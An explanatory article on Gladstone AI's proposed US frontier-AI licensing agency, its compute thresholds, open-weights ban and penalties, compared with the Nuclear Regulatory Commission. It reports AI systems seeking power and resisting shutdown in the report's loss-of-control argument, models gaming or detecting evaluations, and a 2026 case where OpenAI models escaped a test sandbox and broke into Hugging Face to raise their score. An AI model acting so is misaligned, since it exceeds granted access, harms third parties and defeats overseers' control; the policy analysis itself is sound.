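# The Frontier AI Systems Administration: Gladstone AI's proposed licensing agency and the nuclear regulator as its model

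## The State Department report behind the proposal

The Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA) is a proposed US government agency that would write rules for the most advanced artificial intelligence and license the companies that build it. Congress has never created the agency. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) proposes it as one item in a long action plan, which the three authors' consultancy, Gladstone AI, wrote under contract to the US State Department. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year.

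### A four-person firm and a nonproliferation bureau

Gladstone was a four-person firm, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with Jeremie Harris. He and his brother Edouard had earlier run an AI start-up that went through Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley start-up programme. They told VentureBeat that the language model GPT-2 first worried them in 2019. GPT-3 convinced them a year later, because making such models bigger had made them much more capable. They left their company, spent about a year on safety research and briefing defence officials, and in 2022 founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, who described himself to VentureBeat as a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department. Beall ran the firm for a time and left in March 2024 for political work.

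The brothers told TIME for *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* that officials at their early briefings in Washington agreed the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. In late 2021 the brothers reached the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. Its teams already dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and had a mandate to work across agencies on emerging technologies. The bureau's work probably influenced the plan, which relies heavily on arms control terms such as proliferation, safeguards and verification.

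In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract, which public records date to November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The firm delivered the report on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March. The department did not answer when TIME asked what it had decided about AI.

Accounts of the document's length differ, and it is unclear why. TIME reported that the version Gladstone delivered was 247 pages long. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and reviewed the plan that month, counted 284 pages, or 161 without the references and acknowledgements.

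Much of the press coverage emphasized that the State Department had "commissioned" the report, which means only that the department paid for an assessment. The report's first page has a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not reflect those of the department or the government. An official repeated this to CNN, as Egan reports in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*.

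### The argument for intervening

The plan's case starts from the leading companies' stated goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Harris and colleagues define AGI as an AI system that can outperform humans across all economic and strategically relevant domains, including making long-term plans that would work in the real world. This is a higher bar than the usual one in journalism, which is matching people at most tasks. They call a company a frontier lab if it builds cutting-edge general-purpose systems and its research aims at AGI or could plausibly lead there, and they give OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples. By "catastrophic" they mean events up to and including human extinction.

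The report describes two dangers. One is weaponization, in which people use an advanced system to do mass harm. The passages TIME printed describe biological, chemical and cyber attacks that an AI system helps to design or even carries out, and weaponized swarms of robots. Egan reproduces one of the report's examples, a single typed command to crash the North American power grid without leaving a trace.

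An attacker could steal such a system instead of building one. According to the plan, as quoted in TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, many of the labs' technical staff privately judged that their lab's security would not withstand a sustained effort by a sophisticated thief. A developer may also publish a model's weights (the learned parameters that make it run), after which anyone can cheaply strip out its safety training and nobody can recall the copies.

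The other danger is loss of control, which needs no malicious user. It arises when alignment fails, meaning that a system ends up with goals its developers did not intend. The report argues that a very capable system will look for effective ways to reach whatever goal it has, and that for most goals these include gaining power over its surroundings. A system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. In the passages that VentureBeat quotes, the danger comes from the system's competence, because a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal could defeat every attempt to contain it.

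Competition makes both dangers worse. The first company to reach AGI can expect most of the economic reward, so each lab has an immediate incentive to build bigger systems and little incentive to pay for security or safety work that brings in no revenue. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that many executives and staff inside the labs would prefer a more balanced course. If he is right, the labs face a collective action problem, because a lab that slows down alone lets a rival take the lead, and only an authority that binds all of them can remove that disadvantage. The case for a regulator rests on this argument, which would hold even if everyone at the labs were conscientious.

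Gladstone's report advises the government against relying heavily on tests to decide when to step in. A test can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot prove that none exists. A developer who knows the questions in advance can tune a model to pass, and it is easier to teach a model to hide a dangerous behaviour than to remove that behaviour. TIME reports that a source with direct knowledge of one unnamed lab told Gladstone the lab was gaming its evaluations in this way.

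Harris and colleagues conclude that the government has to intervene, and that it needs a wide margin of safety because the harms may be severe and irreversible while their probability is so uncertain. Hence the title: in defence in depth, several controls overlap so that no single failure is fatal. They group their recommendations into five "lines of effort":

1. Interim safeguards, by executive action within one to three years: an AI Observatory to follow the field, temporary duties for developers, a task force to oversee those duties, and controls on the supply chain for advanced AI.
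2. Preparedness, with no date of its own: working groups across agencies, training for officials, warning indicators and contingency plans.
3. Research, also undated: federal money for AI safety and alignment, and technical standards.
4. Legislation, for the long term of four years or more: FAISA, together with civil and criminal liability and emergency powers.
5. International measures, beginning with near-term diplomacy: safeguards in international law, an International AI Agency to verify them, and joint supply-chain controls with allies.

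FAISA therefore comes late in the sequence, making permanent in statute the duties that the executive branch would already have imposed provisionally. Its licences would depend largely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate that figure before training begins. The authors call their recommendations "semi-flexible" and accept that existing offices could perform some of the functions they propose for new bodies.

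### What the interviews can support

Gladstone's main claim to authority is its access to people in government and industry. It spoke with more than two hundred people over thirteen months: officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud providers, safety organisations, security specialists, and formal and informal contacts at the labs. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the team also sought out sceptics and held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction attacked the draft analysis and recommendations.

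That is a reasonable way to collect concerns, but it does not show how common they are. Mowshowitz, who shares most of Gladstone's worries, considered this the weak point. The most alarming testimony about the labs' lack of countermeasures came from about three people, and a sceptic can fairly assume that they were the most worried of the two hundred. He wanted percentages, such as the share of interviewees who thought their own lab was unprepared. He thought the plan would help a newcomer take the subject seriously but would not change an informed sceptic's mind.

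The plan's only set of numbers comes from a small survey. Gladstone asked technical sources at frontier labs for the chance that an AI incident would lead to "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and the answers ran from 4% to 20%. The plan describes these estimates as informal and probably subject to significant bias. One of the Harris brothers later wrote on X that they had asked only "5-10" people, as Krietzberg notes in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*. He added that the 20% was something of an outlier and that those working on the most advanced systems gave the higher figures.

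The wording is also a problem. Mowshowitz asked whether an AI campaign that swung a presidential election would count, and respondents might have disagreed about that. The year passed without the sort of catastrophe the question was meant to cover, but that is little evidence against the estimates, since even the highest was only 20%.

In 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a broader group of machine-learning researchers. Fortune (2026) reports that the typical answers were a 5% chance that AI advances cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. These figures look like Gladstone's, but they concern a far worse outcome and are not tied to a single calendar year, so they cannot support its estimate for 2024. They do show that serious concern extended well beyond a handful of lab employees.

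The report bases its concerns about loss of control on theoretical arguments, guided by experiments on weaker systems, and acknowledges that this method has significant limitations. Krietzberg quotes its admission that "there is no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and adds that it found none that AGI would behave safely either. The report also acknowledges that AI companies may have reasons to exaggerate how close AGI is, and that regulation could prove harmful if the technology develops more slowly than expected. Jeremie Harris sounded more certain in public that week, telling Egan there was a growing body of evidence, some of it empirical, that AI systems above some level of capability could become uncontrollable.

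Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the White House on technology in 2021, said in 2023 that "there's no science in X risk," meaning existential risk. He was speaking of extinction arguments in general, before Gladstone's plan existed, and he wanted attention to go to concrete harms that people already suffer. His criticism fits the probability estimates well. It is weaker against the rest of the argument, because a government that waits for direct evidence about AGI will get it only after somebody has built one, and the weaponization half of the argument does not depend on AGI.

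David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that he saw "a lot of hype" and thought AGI was a long way off, but he also saw real threats to national security and considered the five lines of effort a good way forward. Still, he thought rules for AI would be among the hardest to write, and he was pessimistic that law could bring the technology back under control.

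### Gladstone's answers to its critics

The report anticipates several objections, including that a focus on catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. It argues that a government can work on both, giving each attention in proportion to the threat. Krietzberg faulted the report for leaving out current harms. It acknowledges that other categories of risk are important but places them outside its scope, which seems fair for a document commissioned by a nonproliferation bureau.

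Gladstone argues that the rules would leave most American AI work untouched, and that stronger security would help the United States compete by keeping its best models out of foreign hands. It concedes that a lab which has been moving fast by ignoring risk would have to slow down. The harm to competitiveness would depend on the compute threshold a regulator chose. Mowshowitz expected very little harm at higher thresholds, but grave harm at the low ones Gladstone used as examples, with development moving abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. He also noted that Gladstone had not answered the objection that governments often regulate badly and large companies learn to bend the rules in their own favour.

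They answered that self-regulation is better than nothing but insufficient, and later events have tested this answer more than their others. Voluntary commitments multiplied. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of these frameworks and found a median score of about 18%. A company that copied every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, so companies could evidently do much better with methods already in use.

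Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute in July 2026 and found planning for existential safety the weakest area across the industry. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, so its grades should be read with some care. That same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Fortune also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorized actions. This shows that labs can stop voluntarily, but they did so after something had gone wrong, and no law determined the length of the pause.

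### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The most discussed of those incidents, described in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), bears on both of Gladstone's risks. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, inside what it called a highly isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the internal service from which they could download approved software, used it to enter other OpenAI systems, and reached the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test, then broke into its systems and took information that raised their score.

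Booth reports that observers regard this as the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long feared, although the immediate damage was limited. Others dispute this description. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent did what it was asked and cheated, rather than going rogue. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that investors take stories about dangerous models as signs that the models are powerful.

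Woodward's account is closer to Gladstone's theory than it may seem. Gladstone described a system that pursues an assigned goal by seizing access nobody had granted, which involves no rebellion. But the breach was smaller in scale than what Gladstone called "loss of control", a term it reserved for a system so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. People did contain this one, so the breach is direct evidence for the mechanism but only indirect evidence that it could lead to catastrophe.

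The change since 2024 is clearer for weaponization. When the plan came out, VentureBeat wrote that no AI system could yet fully carry out the attacks the plan described, which included autonomously discovering unknown software flaws. The models in the OpenAI test have since discovered and exploited such a flaw. The Frontier Model Forum, the frontier labs' industry body, now warns that agents with this skill pose significant risks in the hands of malicious actors, but notes that they also help defenders. Biological weapons are harder to judge. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, listed heightened biosecurity risks, automated cyberattacks and loss of control as matters that demand serious attention, and stressed how uncertain all of these scenarios remain.

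## What the agency could do: licences, computing thresholds and penalties

FAISA's main power would be licensing. Under Harris and colleagues' proposal, a frontier developer would need the agency's permission before training a model above a certain size and again before deploying it. The agency could also write binding rules, which would settle most of the questions that matter to developers, such as which models need a licence and what licensees have to do.

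Gladstone left those questions open on purpose. Jeremie Harris said in VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* that the plan sets frameworks based on trends he expected to last, such as the gains from scaling, and leaves some details to those who carry it out. As part of contingency planning, officials would first decide how much warning they need before a dangerous capability spreads, and FAISA would then set limits that give them that much warning.

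Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), a section-by-section review of the full plan, describes a licensee's duties in training, monitoring and deploying a model. One duty is to prevent theft of the model's weights. Mowshowitz pointed out that this security rule also bans open release, because a company that must protect its weights cannot publish them. He found the requirements mostly reasonable if the threshold was right. He thought people who object to such a list really object to any control before the fact and would rather judge developers by outcomes.

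### The example tiers

Gladstone gave an example of how licensing might work, with models sorted into four tiers by training compute. The table compares its figures with those Mowshowitz would have preferred.

| Tier | Gladstone's example | Treatment, as Mowshowitz reads it | Mowshowitz's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10^23 FLOP | Open release presumably allowed | Below 10^24 |
| 2 | From 10^23 | Developer must check the model's MMLU score | From 10^24 |
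| 3 | From 10^24, or 70% on the MMLU | Approval and security duties; no open release | From 10^25 at the lowest, more likely 10^26 |
| 4 | From 10^25 | Forbidden for now, because of the risk of losing control | From 10^27 at the lowest, more likely 10^28 |

The MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. The scheme uses it as a second trigger for Tier 3, so that an unusually capable model is included even if it took little compute to train. But only developers in Tier 2 have to run the test, so a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP would not be tested, however well it might have scored.

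OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but Mowshowitz used an estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP from the forecasting site Metaculus. That puts GPT-4 in Tier 4, along with Google's Gemini Ultra and, just barely, a model called Inflection-2. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, is slightly below the middle of Tier 3 on a logarithmic scale. So the example would have prohibited training models that the public was already using.

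TIME described the example differently, with the ban starting just above the computing power used for GPT-4 and Gemini. The two accounts differ by a factor of about two, which is within the error of any outside estimate of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 would be legal only under TIME's description, but training its successor would have been illegal under either.

Frontier models in 2026 are almost certainly far above every threshold in the example. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, so the best available guide is a projection from older trends. Harris, Harris and Beall (2023), in *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*, their earlier study for the State Department, estimated that the compute of leading models was growing more than fourfold a year. CNAS (2024) estimated that it was doubling every seven months, which is slightly slower. By September 2026, three and a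 half years after GPT-4's release, those rates give an increase of between 64 and 128 times, or roughly 1.3 to 2.7×10^27 FLOP for the largest models. The true figure could be several times lower if growth has slowed. The projection is at or just above 10^27, which Mowshowitz had called the lowest sane and realistic place for a ban, and which looked very permissive in 2024.

Many more models will cross the lower thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but it imposes extra duties above it, whereas Gladstone's example imposes a prohibition.

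### The breakout timeline in numbers

The tiers are based on what Gladstone calls the breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train from scratch a model equal to the current best. Harris and colleagues designed their example to keep that time at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

A simplified calculation shows what such a target demands. It uses round assumptions for illustration and leaves out much that a real regulator would have to consider. The number of chips an actor needs is

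chips = training compute ÷ (time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. Eighteen months is about 4.7×10^7 seconds. Spreading 2.1×10^25 operations over that time takes about 4.4×10^17 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training in 2024, has a peak speed of about 9.9×10^14 operations per second, and at 40% utilisation it delivers about 4×10^14. The answer is roughly 1,100 chips.

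An actor with fewer than about 1,100 chips would need more than 18 months to finish the run, while one with 11,000 would need about eight weeks. Meta expected to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, enough to finish it in less than two days. A government that wanted 18 months' notice would therefore have to know about every unlicensed cluster of more than about 1,100 chips, which is small by the industry's standards. This is one reason the plan pairs licensing with controls on the chip supply.

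Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, because halving the operations also halves the chips. The 2023 survey mentions FlashAttention, a more efficient way of running one of the central computations in a language model, which made training up to three times faster. A developer who got the full benefit would need about 370 chips instead of 1,100.

The effect is much larger over a longer period. CNAS projected that frontier models might use 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s, but that the effective increase, counting better algorithms, might be a million times. This implies a thousandfold gain from algorithms alone. If that gain applied fully to the example, the original 1,100 H100s could train a GPT-4 equivalent in about 13 hours. A single H100 could do it in about a year and a half, and no licensing system could monitor every computer of that size.

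### Examples or recommendations?

Most of the early criticism was about where the thresholds were set. Mowshowitz accepted the structure, which he thought was the only sane one for such a system, but called the thresholds "super aggressive". He doubted that a leak of GPT-3.5's weights would do much harm, whereas the plan calls the leak of a Tier 3 model "an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk". A ban from 10^25 would also require the government to force the withdrawal of existing models above that level or leave their owners with a permanent monopoly, and he wanted neither.

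Ben Brooks, who had led public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, also thought the thresholds were far too low. He made a broader objection in *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source* (2025), warning that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "a new form of digital feudalism".

Edouard Harris replied to both in a comment on Mowshowitz's review. He wrote that all the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", meant to show how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds from the plan's principles. He said any concrete figure risked being out of date within months, which was also why Gladstone wanted the agency to have broad freedom to set its own. Mowshowitz accepted the correction and regretted missing the point, but answered that people would treat the figures as a proposal anyway,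 and that an author should choose examples he would adopt.

The text supports Harris. Even the executive summary describes an "example regulatory regime" and says regulators would set and update their own thresholds. But Gladstone built the example around an 18-month breakout time. A regulator that kept this method but raised the limits would have to accept less warning or make less pessimistic assumptions about what an unlicensed actor could do. Calling the numbers examples doesn't settle how much warning the government needs, and Mowshowitz doesn't answer that question for his preferred thresholds either.

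### A limit that loses its meaning

Commenters on Mowshowitz's review pointed out that any fixed compute threshold protects less over time, because better algorithms make the models trained just below it more capable each year. One commenter doubted that a regulator would be able to lower a threshold once it was law. In that case the first threshold would have to be low enough to allow for future progress, perhaps low enough to exclude GPT-4. Another said that a legal threshold would itself push researchers to get more capability from less compute, which would weaken the link between compute and danger on which the threshold depends.

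Under Gladstone's proposal, TIME reports, the agency could raise the computing threshold once developers had sufficiently proved the safety of the leading models, and lower it if someone found dangerous capabilities in existing ones. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, written about state legislation, similarly argues that any threshold will become obsolete, so the law should make it quick and easy to update.

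Lowering a limit would be much harder than raising one, though, because it would put companies in breach for models they had trained lawfully, and they would fight it. The commenter's doubt seems reasonable, and the plan's flexibility is less useful for lowering limits, which is when safety would need it most.

Regulators would do better to measure more than compute. In *Recommendations*, published in July 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) treats operation counts as a rough first filter for models that need closer scrutiny. NTIA wanted regulators to consider other factors too, including measured capabilities, the quality of the training data and the number of people with access. Its example concerned model size, another common measure. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, beat the company's older 70-billion-parameter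 model on several benchmarks, although only the older model was big enough to meet the federal definition of a model needing attention. Gladstone's MMLU trigger is a modest step toward measuring capability, but a single exam can soon become too easy for new models, and Gladstone warns in its plan that developers can game tests.

The other possible response is to slow algorithmic progress. According to TIME, the plan suggests that the agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient. The reason is that anyone who knows an algorithmic improvement can reuse it at no extra cost, as the 2023 survey observes, whereas each new user has to buy chips. In Mowshowitz's reading, Gladstone also worried about research outside the big labs and gave three examples: FlashAttention, the autonomous-agent program AutoGPT, and DPO, a simpler way to train a model on human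 preferences.

Mowshowitz understood the motive but thought the plan went too far. Gladstone conceded that such controls might harm the US industry and prove impractical. They would also be hard to defend in court, because the First Amendment probably protects algorithms as speech but probably not a model's weights. A court could therefore uphold a ban on releasing weights but strike down a ban on efficiency papers. An American rule also could not bind researchers in other countries.

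The plan, as quoted by TIME, acknowledges that if algorithms keep improving, "it could ultimately become impractical" to contain advanced AI by controlling large concentrations of compute. That would undermine FAISA's licensing thresholds as well as the chip controls. CNAS estimated in 2024 that actors without access to the best hardware would reach any given frontier level only two to three years late, provided algorithmic improvements stayed widely available. On that estimate, compute thresholds would delay these actors, and whether the delay justified the thresholds would depend on how the government used the time.

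### The ban on open weights

Gladstone urged the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models* noted that the rule was likely to affect Meta first, because the company was then expected to release an open model at GPT-4's level. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, saw open source as a route to safer AI.

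Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the authors had spent a lot of time looking for ways to avoid the recommendation. They were persuaded to make it because nobody can reverse a release, even if a model that looked safe at first becomes dangerous when someone later retrains it for an attack. Harris told VentureBeat that no one yet knew how to measure how dangerous a person could make an open model. The 2023 survey estimated that adapting an acquired model for use as a weapon would cost hundreds of dollars.

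Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had some sympathy with this. But he told TIME that US law has limited reach and that a ban might only send open-source developers to Europe. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that keeping weights secret hinders less capable attackers but does little against anyone who can pay for a training run or steal a model.

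Four months after Gladstone, NTIA also considered whether to restrict open weights and came to a different conclusion. It did not find enough evidence to say that restrictions were appropriate, or that they never would be, and it thought an immediate ban would make that evidence harder to collect. NTIA recommended that the government track specific risks, set a threshold for each, and keep the option of restricting future models. It added that the effect of any restriction would depend heavily on whether other countries agreed to it.

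NTIA and Gladstone disagree mainly about who should bear the risk of acting late. By NTIA's own analysis, restrictions work best before an open model acquires a capability, so the government has to act within what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open one. In 2023 Gladstone's survey found that this gap was sometimes under a year. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, which proposes releasing models in stages according to demonstrated safety, puts it at only a few months, which is less time than federal agencies usually take to write a rule.

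Events since then have mostly strengthened Allen's objection. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were soon supplying capable open models to American users, so developers did not have to move abroad. Members of Congress responded in 2025 with bills to keep DeepSeek off government devices. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish their own open models, but a ban like Gladstone's would prevent them from publishing frontier models.

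Harris's point about irreversibility still holds, but it applies equally to a Chinese release, which FAISA could not stop. An American ban would still keep the strongest American models out of circulation, which would matter as long as they were ahead. But it would keep open models of a given capability out of the world altogether only if other governments adopted it too, as the plan's international measures intend.

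Critics call Anthropic's more recent proposals for open models regulatory capture, meaning that large labs would use safety rules to impose costs that smaller rivals cannot afford. According to Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic's answer is to require testing only above a capability threshold and to exempt smaller developers. Mishcon thinks that is the right structure but does not want AI labs to set the threshold alone. Gladstone also warns against burdening small-scale entities, but its example tiers begin at 10^23 FLOP, which would do little to spare them.

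### Liability, crimes and emergency orders

Licensing applies before a model exists, and the plan adds penalties for what happens afterwards. Gladstone proposed them partly because it saw a gap in current law, under which victims may have no claim against the creator of an open model that a criminal uses to harm them. Harris and colleagues want Congress to define who is responsible for damage at every level of the AI supply chain.

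In Mowshowitz's account, the civil part gives developers a duty of care. They would have to prevent inadvertent harm, protect their weights, guard against unauthorized use, and stop their systems from infiltrating those of third parties. The last duty no longer looks speculative, because OpenAI's models infiltrated Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

Mowshowitz reads the proposal as combining strict liability with what amounts to a ban on open weights. Under strict liability, unlike an ordinary duty of care, a developer would pay for harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. It could avoid this liability by opting into Tier 3 and accepting the duties there. Mowshowitz thinks this might replace very low compute thresholds, because developers would judge for themselves whether a model was dangerous and pay for the harm if they were wrong.

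The idea is attractive because a developer usually knows more about its model than a regulator does. It fails for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a firm that expects to go bankrupt anyway has little reason to worry about owing more. Mowshowitz noted that Gladstone had not considered compulsory insurance, which would at least make the developer pay for some of the risk in advance.

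Criminal penalties would cover the most brazen conduct. Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to make wilfully ignoring an order to stop a felony, given what Gladstone believed was at stake. He was less comfortable with an offence of breaching "the conditions", which sounded vague, and he wanted Congress to narrow and carefully codify the list of offences. His caution seems right, because a company can know whether it has been ordered to stop, but whether its monitoring was good enough is often a matter of opinion, and prison is a severe penalty when the breach itself is open to dispute.

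Under the emergency powers, the government could immediately suspend a licence, or order a developer to halt certain capabilities and take precautions. It could even impose a general moratorium on AI development. Companies could later sue for their economic losses if the order proved unjustified. Mowshowitz disliked the framing and thought emergency powers should always make people nervous, but he wanted the government to be able to force a company to stop while officials worked out what was happening.

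The right to sue is the main check on this power, but it could fail in two ways. A moratorium on the whole industry would cost companies enormous sums, so an official facing claims for those losses might hesitate in a real emergency. A court would also struggle to judge whether an order had been justified, because a successful order prevents the event that would have proved the danger. Congress would have to specify what evidence is enough to issue an order, and who bears the burden of proof when one is challenged in court.

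## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, has most of the powers over civilian nuclear technology that Gladstone wanted FAISA to have over AI. It licenses and inspects reactors and nuclear materials, and it can shut down a plant it considers unsafe. It is uncertain whether Gladstone had the NRC in mind. Harris and colleagues write that advanced AI could destabilize global security "in ways reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons". Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the country had dealt with catastrophic risks before, and gave nuclear weapons and biotechnology as examples. But the plan's executive summary, the GZERO interview and TIME's article never mention the NRC.

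The other documented parallels also concern weapons. A nonproliferation bureau commissioned the plan, and the proposed International AI Agency resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. "Defence in depth" is a basic principle of reactor safety, but soldiers and computer security specialists use the phrase too. Readers therefore draw the link with the NRC themselves, mainly because the proposed agency, like the NRC, would make a company get permission twice. The comparison is still useful because the NRC has more than fifty years of experience with this kind of licensing.

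### Separating regulation from promotion

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the conflicting jobs of encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, critics in the 1960s increasingly complained that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. By 1974, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs.

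On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy. The NRC opened on 19 January 1975 and took over regulation. A second new agency took the rest of the AEC's work and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

Gladstone proposed FAISA as a separate regulator, so regulation would be separate from promotion from the start. If Congress instead gave the licensing power to an existing department that also promotes American AI, it would recreate the AEC's conflict.

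### One reactor's path through licensing

TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, is building a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, that is cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. It applied for a construction permit in March 2024. Such an application includes a safety analysis, which describes the design, possible accidents and the systems meant to contain them. NRC staff accepted the application in May 2024 and began their formal review. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*, the staff expected to need 27 months but issued the final safety evaluation on 1 December 2025, about eight months early. An independent panel of reactor experts also reviewed the design, and the staff assessed the environmental effects separately.

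The commissioners approved the permit in early March 2026, and construction began in April, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). To run the reactor, TerraPower still needs an operating licence, which requires a final safety analysis. News From The States reports that TerraPower will apply for it in 2027 or early 2028. At both stages the burden is on the applicant to persuade the NRC that there is "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection for the public, not on the NRC to prove that the plant is dangerous.

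The NRC continues to oversee plants after licensing them. Its inspectors work full time at operating power plants, and it can fine a company, order changes, or suspend or revoke the company's licence. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers damage to the public. The owner of a large nuclear power plant must buy private insurance, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every owner in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry's liability ends at that total, and Congress decides whether to provide more. After a serious accident, the operator gives up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

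This would supply the compulsory insurance missing from Gladstone's plan. But the cap is low for a major disaster. Japan's official estimate of the cost of the Fukushima accident is well over $100 billion, and Gladstone was worried about events much worse than Fukushima.

| | NRC | FAISA, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Reactors, fuel plants and nuclear materials | Frontier models above a compute threshold |
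| When approval is needed | Before construction and again before operation | Before training and again before deployment |
| Burden of proof | On the applicant | On the developer; above the highest threshold, a ban until there is enough evidence of safety |
| Inspection | Full-time inspectors at operating power plants | Monitoring duties for developers, and possibly monitoring built into chips |
| Power to stop operation | Orders to change, suspend or revoke a licence | Suspension, orders to halt, and a moratorium on the whole industry |
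| Liability | Compulsory insurance and a shared industry fund, with a cap | A duty of care, with strict liability that a developer could avoid by accepting licence duties |

Gladstone's ban on the largest training runs has a nuclear precedent, although it looks like the biggest departure from the NRC. Reactor sizes grew so fast in the 1960s that in 1973 the AEC stopped approving designs above 3,800 megawatts of heat output until it had more experience with big plants.

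### Where reactors and models differ

A reactor stays where its owner built it, and engineers can list most of the ways it might fail. This lets them estimate risk by multiplication. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators all fail on one such occasion in 1,000, and the crew then fails to restore power in time on one occasion in ten. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is

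0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 per year

or once in 200,000 years. Analysts repeat the exercise for a great many sequences and add up the results. The NRC's usual benchmark for the total is one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation.

Nobody can yet do this for a frontier model, because there is no agreed list of failures and little data on how often each safeguard works. Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if safeguards fail independently, or if the analyst allows for the ways they fail together. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators at once. An AI system could similarly defeat several safeguards by deceiving both its evaluators and the software that monitors it. Gladstone's plan warns that tests of very capable models may fail because the model recognises that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when testing reactor equipment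 such as pumps.

Recent proposals have not closed this gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework from OpenAI and found that its provisions for overriding state laws were much more developed than its measurement methods, its thresholds and the institutions that would assess models.

This is a serious objection to copying today's NRC, but a less serious one to licensing in general. The first major study to calculate reactor risk in this way came out in 1975, after the AEC had licensed dozens of plants by relying on expert judgement, strong containment buildings, distance from cities and generous margins. Gladstone's request for a wide margin of safety fits that older method. Its drawback is that a regulator that can't measure a risk will forbid some things that are safe.

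Timing is a harder problem. A new reactor holds no nuclear fuel during construction, so the NRC can issue a construction permit and leave many questions for later. An AI model may be dangerous before its release. A thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. FAISA would therefore have to settle more than the NRC does at its first approval, when it would know the least about the model.

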